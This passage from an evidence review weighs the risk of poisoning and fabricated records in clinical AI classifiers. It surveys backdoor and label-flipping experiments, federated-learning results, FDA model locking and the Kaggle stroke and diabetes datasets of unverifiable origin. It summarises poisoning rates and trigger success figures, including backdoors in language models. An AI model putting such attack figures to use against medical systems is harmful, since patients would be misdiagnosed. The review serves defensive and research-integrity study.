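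The success rates in the article's table are a further problem because they give the percentage of inputs *containing the trigger* on which the model misbehaves. A class-wide error in patient records has no trigger, so a rate of 60% or 95% can't be used to estimate how much sensitivity a thyroid classifier would lose. None of the table's six rows covers a classifier that works from a short list of test results and symptoms. The 2014 study tested such models with artificial records, but it falls outside the period that the review covers. There may be little evidence of this kind. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, call security research on health care AI "highly unbalanced" in the settings and threat models it covers.

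The authors concede that they tested no hospital systems and that feasibility may depend on local security and on how a hospital has set up its model. They also note that published experiments have only covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, while health care increasingly uses models with 100 billion or more.

Backdoor results may be misleading about class-wide errors, because a backdoor is designed to pass ordinary tests. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on collaborative training in which an attacker poisoned 10% of the data and made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. They expected a developer to catch this before deploying the model, because it would perform poorly on validation data. If they are right, and the developer has some correctly labelled patients to test the model on, an attack that made a model consistently miss one diagnosis might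 be discovered much sooner than Abtahi and colleagues' estimates imply.

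## The view that the danger is still mostly experimental

Gu and colleagues expect that a developer would catch a class-wide attack during validation. This is one of several reasons to think that laboratory results overstate the practical risk, though nobody seems to accept all of them. Much of the criticism comes from people who design poisoning attacks, and some of them also consider today's defences inadequate.

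Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, say that some published threat models are impractical. One attack they discuss works only if the attacker controls the entire training set. Others need so much computation that they may not scale to large modern networks. But they also report that people have already poisoned systems in practice. They answer the question in their subtitle, "Are We There Yet?", with a no for both attacks and defences.

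Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, checked such assumptions against practice by surveying 271 people who work with AI, about 15% of them at health care companies. They concluded that the conditions for poisoning exist in some organisations, but that research is "often too generous with the attacker". Of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Most respondents took either none of their data or a large share of it from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and a share between 10% and 30% was the least common.

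The gap has not closed since. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two kinds of attack but leaves to future work the cases where the attacker controls only a limited part of the training process and where the developer validates the data first. Both conditions would usually hold in a hospital.

### What has to happen before a patient comes to harm

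For fabricated records to harm a patient, somebody must be able to add them at the source ($W$), they must survive cleaning ($C$), a developer must train a model on them ($T$), the model must pass validation ($V$), and clinicians must act on its errors ($H$). The probability of harm from one attempt is

$$P(W)\,P(C\mid W)\,P(T\mid W,C)\,P(V\mid W,C,T)\,P(H\mid W,C,T,V)$$

If each factor were one half, the result would be about 3%. If each were 90%, it would be 59%. Nobody appears to have measured these factors for hospitals, so the formula can't establish how large the danger is. A typical experiment leaves out the first three factors, in effect setting them to 1, because the researcher starts with the poisoned records already in the training set.

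Practitioners mention write access more than any other condition. In Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey, 71.6% of respondents said that third parties could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said that the data were public. Chang and colleagues judge that cybercriminals typically lack direct control of a health care model's training data, though they might get in through phishing, and that clinicians can usually only query the model and choose its inputs. In an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked people why they thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work. Lack of access was the most common reason. One respondent explained that the data came from "clinical studies we conduct ourselves". In eight replies, practitioners doubted that anybody would want to attack.

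Cleaning the training data gives a developer some protection against poisoning. Cinà and colleagues explain that poisoned examples usually have to look very different from genuine ones with the same label to shift the model much, and outlier detection searches for that difference. Less conspicuous examples are harder to find but do less damage. However, Cinà and colleagues warn that attackers can get around such filters.

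The results for language models may be misleading here. On 4 December 2026, Anand's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* repeated the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model. Anand explains that a few hundred files easily escape notice because the training data for generative AI are vast and varied. This explanation doesn't apply to a table that records the same 29 variables for every patient, because such a table is far more uniform. This doesn't prove that false rows would stand out. More than half of the respondents in the 2023 survey worked with fewer than about 1,000 features, often with many records, and Grosse and colleagues knew of no in-depth security research on such data.

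Cinà and colleagues, like NIST, expect routine tests to catch attacks on overall accuracy, at least when a customer validates a model trained by an outside company. According to *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), many poisoning attacks do not change a model's performance in validation. Routine tests could catch or miss a class-wide error, depending on whether the developer checks sensitivity for each class.

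The last condition depends on how much a clinic relies on the classifier. Poisoning experiments generally measure only the model's predictions, so they don't estimate how often a clinician would correct them.

### One dishonest hospital among fifty

Abtahi and colleagues consider a malicious hospital in a consortium of 50. The most reassuring evidence about this scenario comes from *Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021). Two of its four authors work at Google, which uses federated learning for its phone keyboard.

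Earlier studies assumed that attackers could control up to 25% of participants, which would mean 250 million phones for a phone keyboard with about a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that an attacker who can only poison data might realistically reach 0.1% of devices. At that level, even their own improved attacks lowered accuracy on three standard datasets by only 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points. They also simulated federations of 50 institutions, such as banks and hospitals, and found data poisoning "completely ineffective".

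This held even when the server simply averaged the updates $u_i$ from the $n$ participants:

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

With 50 equal participants, one poisoned update has a weight of 2%. An attacker who can only change records also can't choose the update freely, since it has to result from training on those records. An attacker who takes over a participant's software can submit any numbers, and this did much more damage in the experiments with phones. On one dataset, compromising only 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy by 10 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such a takeover unlikely at hospitals, which join under contract and have professionals to maintain their software, but they did not test this.

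A larger limitation for the present question is that the study covers only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on every kind of input. It leaves out attacks on one group of inputs, which Shejwalkar and colleagues class as targeted. A federated model could keep nearly all its average accuracy and still miss a rare cancer. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that one hospital's false records could ruin a shared model, but much weaker evidence against the scenario Abtahi and colleagues describe.

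### Fixed models and approved updates

A false record that enters a hospital database today cannot affect a model that has finished training. According to *AEGIS*, an article on governing medical AI that changes after release, manufacturers generally lock the parameters of their AI devices once a regulator has authorised them. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

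Algorithms are locked because of a concern about safety and effectiveness. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the concern that an algorithm that kept learning could drift away from the version the FDA reviewed, and might no longer be safe or effective. This has little to do with poisoning, but locking also helps against it, because the attacker has to act before training or wait for the next version.

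Manufacturers in the United States can now prepare for that next version with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what effects the changes may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission. The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the principles behind them, lists possible triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a drop in performance or a weekly or monthly schedule. On a monthly schedule, records could pass from the clinic into a new version of the model within weeks.

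But a plan also imposes tests, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says it is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". The update to Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows what the tests can involve. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears). The developers used a locked test set and kept every patient in it out of the training data. They also had to show that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. If false records had taught the new version to miss the disease, these checks would have had a good chance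 of exposing the problem, as long as the test labels were right.

The European Union takes a similar approach. Under its AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes the provider defined at the first assessment do not. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how precisely the provider must define those changes.

### The record of known incidents

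As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a clinical classifier in use, and the attacks that Abtahi and colleagues describe are hypothetical.

Cinà and colleagues count two cases outside medicine as poisoning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users in 2016, and a group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, two of the 139 practitioners (1.4%) reported poisoning. One gave a vague account. The other described a partner company's employees who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. These employees were insiders doing routine data work, much like the attackers Abtahi and colleagues imagine, but they spoiled labels rather than inventing records, and their industry is unknown.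 A third respondent had seen something "kind of like a poisoning attack", which turned out to be a badly configured filter.

How much the silence in medicine means depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Let $d$ be the probability that someone notices an attack, recognises it as deliberate and reports it. If there have been $N$ independent attacks, the probability of no reports at all is

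$$(1-d)^N$$

If $d$ is 50%, the chance that ten attacks would produce no report is about 0.1%. If $d$ is 5%, that chance is 60%, and it would take 59 attacks to give a 95% chance of at least one report. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks, but weak evidence against a handful of inconspicuous ones, and it is not yet evidence against an attack made last month.

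Several things suggest that $d$ is low. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in a model's performance because such a decline is not a reportable event. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that clean data would have given it 85%. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that organisations had no guidance on how to describe an AI security incident, although its proposed scheme has since become the basis of a European reporting standard. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners in 2023 how likely they thought they were to notice an attack, but discarded the answers as uninformative.

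Other AI incidents do come to light. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near misses, held 1,366 entries by March 2026. In October, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) described a privacy breach in which the hospital could identify and write to the people affected. After a poisoning attack, a hospital would have to realise that a run of missed diagnoses had a common cause before it could do the same.

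### The reply from those who think medicine exposed

Abtahi and colleagues assume the attacker is an employee who already has access, so the first condition is met. If the other four factors stayed at one half, the probability of harm would double from about 3% to 6%. The employee may also know which checks the records go through, which would raise the second factor too. The 71.6% in the 2023 survey concerns third parties, so it isn't evidence against this point. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they could ask only about routes known to practitioners, and that the real threat may be higher.

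The other part of the reply is that models increasingly learn from records that hospitals produce every day. In the interview with Karolinska Institutet, Abtahi says the invented histories in the false-visit scenario could later become retraining data for several AI systems at once. For authorised devices, this is still mostly a prospect. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues showing that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use change control plans. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients may be able to retrain it more freely, but there seem to be no figures on how many do so or how often.

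Locking also does not protect against false records that were in the training set before the model was finished. An insider who added them during the original data collection would not need any later retraining, and the manufacturer would lock the model with the error already in it.

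## The view that unverified data is the nearer problem

The disagreement so far has been about attackers. Researchers who study research integrity (whether published findings are honest and reliable) point out that, without any attacker, developers have already trained clinical models on patient records whose origin nobody can establish. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, published in *BMC Medicine* on 4 June. They traced two datasets through the medical literature and found signs that a few of the resulting models had reached clinics.

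### Two datasets with no recorded origin

Alexander Gibson was looking for data for his doctorate at Queensland University of Technology when he came across Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share datasets and compete to build models. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Gibson found plenty of health data there but could not find out where it came from.

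He and three colleagues picked two large public tables of patient data that other researchers had used widely, the Stroke Prediction Dataset and the Diabetes Prediction Dataset. The stroke table gives each patient's age, marital status, type of work, average blood glucose, body mass index, smoking habits and a few other details, with a label of 1 for patients who had a stroke and 0 for those who did not. *Stroke Data*, a web page that reproduces the dataset's description, lists the origin as "Confidential Source" and includes a request to use the data only for education.

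Gibson and colleagues checked the documentation of both datasets against nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a set of guidelines on what developers of clinical prediction models should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues, extended guidance from 2015 to cover machine learning. Gary Collins is also one of the Kaggle study's four authors. Both datasets scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026). The documentation gave no information on when, where, why or how the records were collected.

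Developers can usually do better than that. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review that applied the same guidelines to 36 studies, found that nearly all of them reported their data sources, dates and settings.

The missing dates would matter even if every record were genuine. A model meant to predict strokes has to learn from measurements taken before the stroke. The label in the stroke table records only that a patient had a stroke, so a developer can't tell whether the glucose level and smoking habits were recorded before or after it. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* describes a similar limitation in kidney research. Of the 169 studies in that review, 60 used the same public dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it, and all 60 detected existing disease rather than predicting future disease.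 The review gives no indication that the 400 cases are false, but it shows how many models can depend on one small dataset.

A score of zero does not show that records are false, because TRIPOD+AI covers what somebody has written down about the data. A hospital that had lost its paperwork would score badly even if its patients were real, and a careful forger could score well by supplying dates, places and a plausible reason for collecting the fabricated records.

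### Why the records looked wrong

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the records raised suspicions of fabrication because they included thousands of duplicated patient observations and had very few missing values. Gibson said anyone doing basic checks would have seen at once that the data did not look real.

Real medical records usually have gaps, like the question marks in the Garvan thyroid data. If a table has ten entries for each patient, and each entry independently has a 5% chance of being missing, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the records would be complete. A table with almost no gaps is therefore odd. But someone may have deleted the incomplete records before uploading the file, and the smoking column in the stroke table does have an "Unknown" category.

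Duplicates can have an innocent explanation too, because two real patients may happen to have the same values. With $n$ patients and $K$ equally likely combinations of values, the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2K}$$

For 100,000 patients, that gives about 5,000 matching pairs if there are a million combinations, and only about 5 if there are a billion. So the strength of this evidence depends on how precisely a table records each measurement. Someone could also have copied rows by accident.

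Duplicates, whatever their cause, make a model look better in testing than it is. If a developer holds back a random 20% of the records for testing, and one of them has an exact copy elsewhere in the file, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. The model is then tested on a record it has already learned from.

Gibson and colleagues were more cautious in the journal than in their preprint. In the abstract of the February preprint, which Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026) quotes, they cited evidence that the datasets were "likely to be simulated or fabricated". In the abstract of the published article, they dropped that phrase and said that they could not verify that either dataset was authentic, and that nobody should use them to inform research or practice.

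The published wording fits the evidence better. The same odd patterns could come from a simulation made with no intent to deceive, from real records altered to protect privacy, or from invented patients passed off as real. Only the last would be fabricated records as this report uses the term, and nobody can tell from the table alone what its maker intended. The recommendation doesn't depend on which it was, because a clinician has no good reason to trust a model when nobody can say whether the patients in its data existed.

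A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that sharing synthetic data on the site is "entirely legitimate", and that "these datasets" are meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical research. Hosting synthetic data is reasonable, since developers need practice data, but Kaggle relies on users to say where their data came from. Its representatives told Gibson that they were working on better ways to highlight synthetic data.

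Some researchers who used the stroke data attributed it to a source that it does not have. Retraction Watch reports that two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization or electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, believes most of these authors were lying, because they named different sources for the same data. Some of them may have repeated a guess they had read elsewhere.

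Researchers can use such data honestly. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* says that its 1,000 public records can't be confirmed as coming from real patients and are therefore used only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

### How far the models travelled

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models on one of the two datasets. (News reports from before June give the preprint's figure of 124.) Researchers in 32 countries wrote these studies. According to The Medical Republic, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles included practical recommendations. Developers had also built 11 of the models into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic reported on Gibson's study.

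Three other models had evidence of use in clinical practice, presumably the three claims that Retraction Watch describes. In one article the authors said that a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, in another that their model had diagnosed a stroke, and in a third that they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. This evidence is thin because the first claim is about the future and all three come from people with an interest in making their work sound useful. Finding out whether any doctor relied on the predictions would take a visit or a phone call to the clinics.

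Caltech and the University of Southern California hold a medical device patent that cites one of the models, according to Retraction Watch. The citation does not mean that the device contains the model or that anyone has built the device.

The models spread more widely through other research. Gibson and colleagues found citations to them in 86 review articles, which doctors and guideline writers often read in place of the original studies. Barnett calls this "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review go back to check the data. For example, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, includes ten articles that used data from Kaggle and three that used electronic health records. A reader might treat similar results from those ten articles as separate pieces of evidence, although some of the models could have learned from the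 same table. However, Gibson and colleagues found no policy document that cited any of the 125 studies.

Some authors seem to have treated a dataset's web address as its provenance. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, a *PLOS One* article about federated learning, gives the Kaggle address of the stroke dataset in its data collection section and then describes the columns. A reader can use the address to find the file, but not the hospital or the patients. Graham Walker, whose company makes clinical decision tools, blamed everyone from the model builders to the review authors, writing that "each layer assumed the previous one had done the work."

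### Retractions, and the dataset that Kaggle removed

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, one paper's corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. He argued that this made the data a commonly accepted resource. The journal *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April 2026 because the authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy.

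Other publishers have moved more slowly. In May, Retraction Watch counted 11 of the papers in Springer Nature journals. The publisher had retracted three and was investigating three more. MDPI, which had also published 11, said it was investigating, and Elsevier, which had published nine, said it would look into the matter. Barnett and Gibson had asked for an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, for all 125 articles. By 10 July, journals had retracted seven of them, according to QUT.

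The retraction notices are worded as carefully as the published study. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a scathing blog post about research that uses Kaggle data, reproduces a notice from June. In it, the editors name both datasets, say that their "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed", and state that they no longer have confidence in the results, but they do not say that anyone made the patients up.

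In July, Kaggle removed a stroke dataset that was not one of the two in the study. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* identifies it as "Facial droop and facial paralysis image", a set of photographs supposedly of 1,024 different stroke patients. Barnett and Gibson had found duplicates in it, as well as photographs of children, people with Bell's palsy (a facial weakness that a stroke does not cause) and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. A *Scientific Reports* paper had used the dataset to train a model for detecting strokes in real time.

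Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but nothing happened. He then used a reverse image search to match four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained to Kaggle about its copyright, and Kaggle took the collection down. The page now shows an unexplained error message, so a developer who downloaded the photographs last year would not learn from it that anything was wrong with them. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on 29 June, but at least two other papers published in 2026 also used the collection.

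The Stroke Prediction Dataset was still online when Retraction Watch reported the removal in late July. There appears to be no report that Kaggle has removed the diabetes dataset, and a spokesperson had said in May that neither dataset broke the site's terms of service. Researchers also continued to use the stroke dataset. In a preprint from early July, one team justified using it by saying that it was widely adopted and had featured in more than 100 research articles, a figure they took from Barnett's work warning people not to use it.

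### Earlier cases

The best-known recent case of disputed patient data in medicine involved journal studies rather than a classifier. In May 2020, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published studies of covid-19 patients that used data from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had gathered records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. The *Lancet* study covered about 96,000 patients and linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death, and the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Outside researchers soon noticed inconsistencies in the data. Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data, and both journals retracted the studies on 4 June, less than two weeks after the *Lancet* study appeared.

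Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026) explains that many journals ask authors to sign a statement that they "had full access to all the data in the study" and take responsibility for its accuracy. This statement is directly relevant to the Surgisphere problem, because the company kept the records from people who wanted to check them. It would do very little about the Kaggle datasets, because anyone can already download the full stroke table and still have no way to trace a row to a patient.

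Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, cites the Surgisphere retractions in discussing a more recent failure that did involve machine learning. Someone had taken photographs of children from websites related to autism and uploaded them to Kaggle to train a model to detect autism from a face. According to Smut Clyde, there were 2,940 photographs, half labelled autistic. Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses. By December 2025, more than 90 published papers had used the collection, and Dominy reports that the problem was not exposed until a reviewer of a later manuscript noticed it.

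After Kaggle took down the autism photographs, the uploader put them on Google Drive, and other users posted copies, including an enlarged version with 3,374 images. *Copycats* (2024), an analysis of medical image datasets on Kaggle and the similar site Hugging Face, concludes that how such sites govern their data fails to maintain the quality and documentation that medical data need. Some institutions spend much more on data quality. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, for example, employs full-time staff to validate new data before adding them to its databases.

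### How this differs from an attack

The Kaggle cases provide evidence about steps that poisoning experiments usually leave out. Any user could upload a table, more than a hundred research teams trained models on one of two tables that nobody could verify, and reviewers approved the results. At least a few of the teams then said they were putting their models to use. This shows that unverified records can enter medical research and reach practice without a security breach.

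These cases involve public data and academic journals, however. They are much weaker evidence about models that hospitals train on their own patients or that manufacturers submit to the FDA. A hospital at least knows which clinic each of its records came from, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they established their reference standard.

The publications and signs of use that Gibson and colleagues counted also don't show whether someone could make a model fail on a chosen class of patients. If the stroke table is entirely invented, it contains no genuine records for training a comparison model, and a model trained on it has learned whatever the inventor assumed about strokes. Its mistakes could fall on any group, and finding out which would require testing the models on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. There is also no evidence that the people who uploaded the tables wanted a model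 to make mistakes.

A basic check for duplicates and missing values was also enough to raise doubts about these tables, but most users apparently never ran one. Someone trying to mislead a model would presumably take more care, so these checks would protect a hospital better against careless data than against an attacker. Tracing records to their source could help with both.

The frequency of the problem strongly supports the view that unverified data is the nearer threat. Two such datasets were used in 125 studies, while no poisoning of a clinical classifier in use has been publicly documented. The evidence of harm is weaker, because nobody has counted the patients these models misdiagnosed. Nobody knows how common such datasets are, either. Gibson and colleagues chose two that were popular and poorly documented, so their results can't be extended to the other half a million on Kaggle. Barnett's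 team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the problem is enormous or they were "just unlucky".

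## How many false records does it take?

The Kaggle tables raised suspicion because the odd patterns appeared throughout. A few false records among thousands of real ones would be harder to spot, so a hospital deciding how closely to inspect its data needs to know how few can do harm. Published figures range from a single record to half the training set. They differ mostly because the researchers wanted the models to make different kinds of errors.

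### The experiments compared

Some researchers tried to lower a medical model's accuracy for everyone. Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, tampered with the training data of a simulated patient-monitoring system. Chang and colleagues ran their own experiments alongside their survey, several of them on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, used electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and also tried to lower accuracy on one class at a time. Zhao and Lao (2020) had already tried this with photographs in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*.

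Other researchers planted backdoors. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) described what they believed was the first backdoor in a model trained on electronic health records. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning*, a follow-up by Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), describes an attack that needed fewer poisoned records.

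Two studies from November 2026, Alparslan's *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* and Nassiri, Challa and colleagues' *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested tabular foundation models. These models read a table of labelled records when they make a prediction and need no training on it beforehand.

| Aim | Study | Data | Model | Amount poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
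| Lower overall accuracy | Newaz and colleagues, 2020 | Simulated medical devices | Random forest (many decision trees that vote) and three others | 30% | Forest lost 2 points of accuracy, the others 27 to 28 |
| Lower overall accuracy | Chang and colleagues, 2024 | Deaths in MIMIC-III | Six types | 10% | Five lost 0 to 2.3 points, a decision tree 8.9 |
| Lower overall accuracy | Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025 | ECGs | Neural network | All labels at two of five contributors | Accuracy fell from 89% to 34% or 26.5% |
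| Damage one class | Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025 | ECGs | Neural network | One class's labels at two of five contributors | Overall accuracy fell from 89% to 83% |
| Damage one class | Zhao and Lao, 2020 | Photographs of ten kinds of thing | Neural network | 50% | Target class lost 51 points, the others 5 or less |
| Damage one class | Nassiri and colleagues, 2026 | Network traffic | TabPFN and TabICL | 20% | Overall accuracy 99% and 88% |
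| Backdoor | Joe and colleagues, 2021 | Deaths in MIMIC-III | Three types | Under 5% | 97% success on average |
| Backdoor | Joe and colleagues, 2022 | Deaths in MIMIC-III | Simplest of four types | 0.4% | 98% success |
| Backdoor | Chang and colleagues, 2024 | ECGs | Neural network | 5% | 98% success |
| Backdoor | Nassiri and colleagues, 2026 | Network traffic | TabPFN and TabICL | 0.5% | 96% and 99.7% success |
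| Change one prediction | Alparslan, 2026 | 30 general datasets | TabPFN and TabICL | One row | 65% and 53% of correct predictions flipped |

The results column mixes accuracy with backdoor success rates, which count only inputs containing the trigger, so the figures don't share one scale.

### Wrong labels scattered at random

Chang and colleagues trained six types of model on data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether each patient would die. They reversed the labels of randomly chosen patients and repeated each test five times. With 10% of the labels wrong, five of the six types were almost unaffected.

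A little algebra shows why. Suppose that a share $q$ of the patients with some pattern of results die, and that someone reverses a random share $\rho$ of all the labels. The share of these patients labelled as deaths becomes

$$q' = (1-\rho)\,q + \rho\,(1-q)$$

which rearranges to

$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\rho)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\rho$ is below one half, $q'$ stays on the same side of one half as $q$. If 10% of these patients die and 30% of the labels are wrong, the data will show 34% dying, and a model that predicts the more common outcome will still predict survival. The wrong labels shrink the difference between groups of patients without reversing it, and with thousands of records a model can usually still detect it.

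At $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the data show half the patients in every group dying, whatever the group's true death rate. The labels then carry no information about the patients, and accuracy fell sharply for all six models. The support vector machine's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 11.5%.

Those two numbers add up to 100% because the support vector machine seems to have switched from predicting survival for everyone to predicting death for everyone. In the 2022 backdoor study, which used the same prediction task, Joe and colleagues report that 11.5% of the test patients died. Predicting survival for everyone would therefore be right 88.5% of the time, and predicting death for everyone 11.5% of the time. With half the labels reversed, deaths and survivals are about equally common in the data, so a slight imbalance can lead the model to predict either one. The average of 11.5% implies that it predicted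 death in all five runs, which would rarely happen by chance, so something in the set-up may have favoured that label.

This also makes the result at 10% less reassuring than it looks. If the support vector machine predicted that everybody would survive even when the labels were right, its sensitivity to deaths was already zero, and wrong labels could not lower it. The best of the six models, a random forest, had an accuracy of 91.2% with correct labels, less than 3 points above what a model could score by predicting that every patient would survive. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the wrong labels made the models miss more of the patients who died.

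The decision tree behaved differently because a tree can keep dividing the patients until each final group contains only one or a few of them. It then more or less copies the label of one past patient. If its accuracy was $a$ before, and a share $\rho$ of the labels it copies are now wrong, its accuracy should become

$$(1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,(1-a)$$

For a starting accuracy of 86.5%, this formula gives 79% when 10% of the labels are wrong, 65% when 30% are wrong and 50% when half are wrong. Chang and colleagues measured 78%, 63% and 48%. A random forest reduces the problem by training each tree on a different random sample of the records and letting the trees vote, so the others usually outvote a tree that has copied a wrong label. With 30% of the labels wrong, the forest still scored 81%.

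In 2020, Newaz and colleagues found a similar gap between a forest and a single tree, but much larger losses in other kinds of model. They used 17,000 examples from public data on heart rate, blood sugar, oxygen and other measurements to train models to recognise eleven conditions, including high blood pressure, sleep and stroke. Poisoning 10% of the training data lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, which weights each feature and adds up the results, by 9.3 points. In the MIMIC-III experiment, the same kind of model lost 0.1 points at the same poisoning rate.

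One reason may be that a model sorting patients into eleven conditions cannot score 88% by giving everyone the same answer, so its accuracy has further to fall. The poisoning may also have been different. Newaz and colleagues write that they altered the "vital status" of the training data, which could mean the measurements, the diagnoses or both. Their result is best treated as an early sign that poisoning could damage this kind of system, since the patient data combined separate databases and the system was only simulated.

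Chang and colleagues consider a 50% poisoning rate generally impractical. Even 10% would require many false records in a large hospital, and if the attacker assigned wrong labels at random, many of those records would have little effect because the model averages out their errors.

### Backdoors need fewer records

The 2021 backdoor study used records from 21,139 intensive-care patients, with 17 measurements for each over 48 hours. Joe and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training data and tested three kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network designed for sequences. With less than 5% poisoned, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer for an average of 97% of records containing the trigger. They predicted about as well as before on records without the trigger.

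A year later, the follow-up reached 98% success on the simplest of its models with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, while the earlier method needed 3% to do as well. If all 21,139 patients had been in the training set, those rates would have meant about 85 and 630 records. The models and data had hardly changed, but the researchers had found a trigger that was easier for a model to learn. A published minimum is therefore only the smallest number that has worked so far, and a hospital that treated 3% as a safe limit in 2021 would have been wrong by 2022.

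When 2% of the training data was poisoned and the trigger was present, all four models in the follow-up did worse than random guessing at predicting which patients would die. Joe and colleagues also concentrated the effect on patients who weighed more than 80 kg. The trigger still had to be in a patient's record, so this was not a class-wide error. The researchers in both studies altered existing records and their labels rather than inventing patients.

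The ECG experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how abruptly a backdoor can start to work. They used 8,528 recordings and a neural network that had won a competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms. With a short trigger and 1% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor never worked. At 5%, it worked 97.7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary recordings dropped only from 85% to 83%. In their mortality experiment, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 94% success rate against logistic regression.

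Spreading the ECGs across 100 simulated participants in federated learning made the backdoor less reliable. It worked 23% of the time when 20% of the participants each poisoned 10% of their data, and 71% of the time when half of them each poisoned 40%. The share of data each malicious participant poisoned seems to have mattered more than the number of malicious participants. When each poisoned 10%, the success rate stayed between 17% and 24% whether 20% or half of the participants were malicious.

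Experiments on images show the same contrast between aims. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, backdoors succeeded on 97% to 100% of the pictures containing the trigger at every poisoning rate tested. They reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, whereas label flipping reduced it visibly.

### One record against one patient

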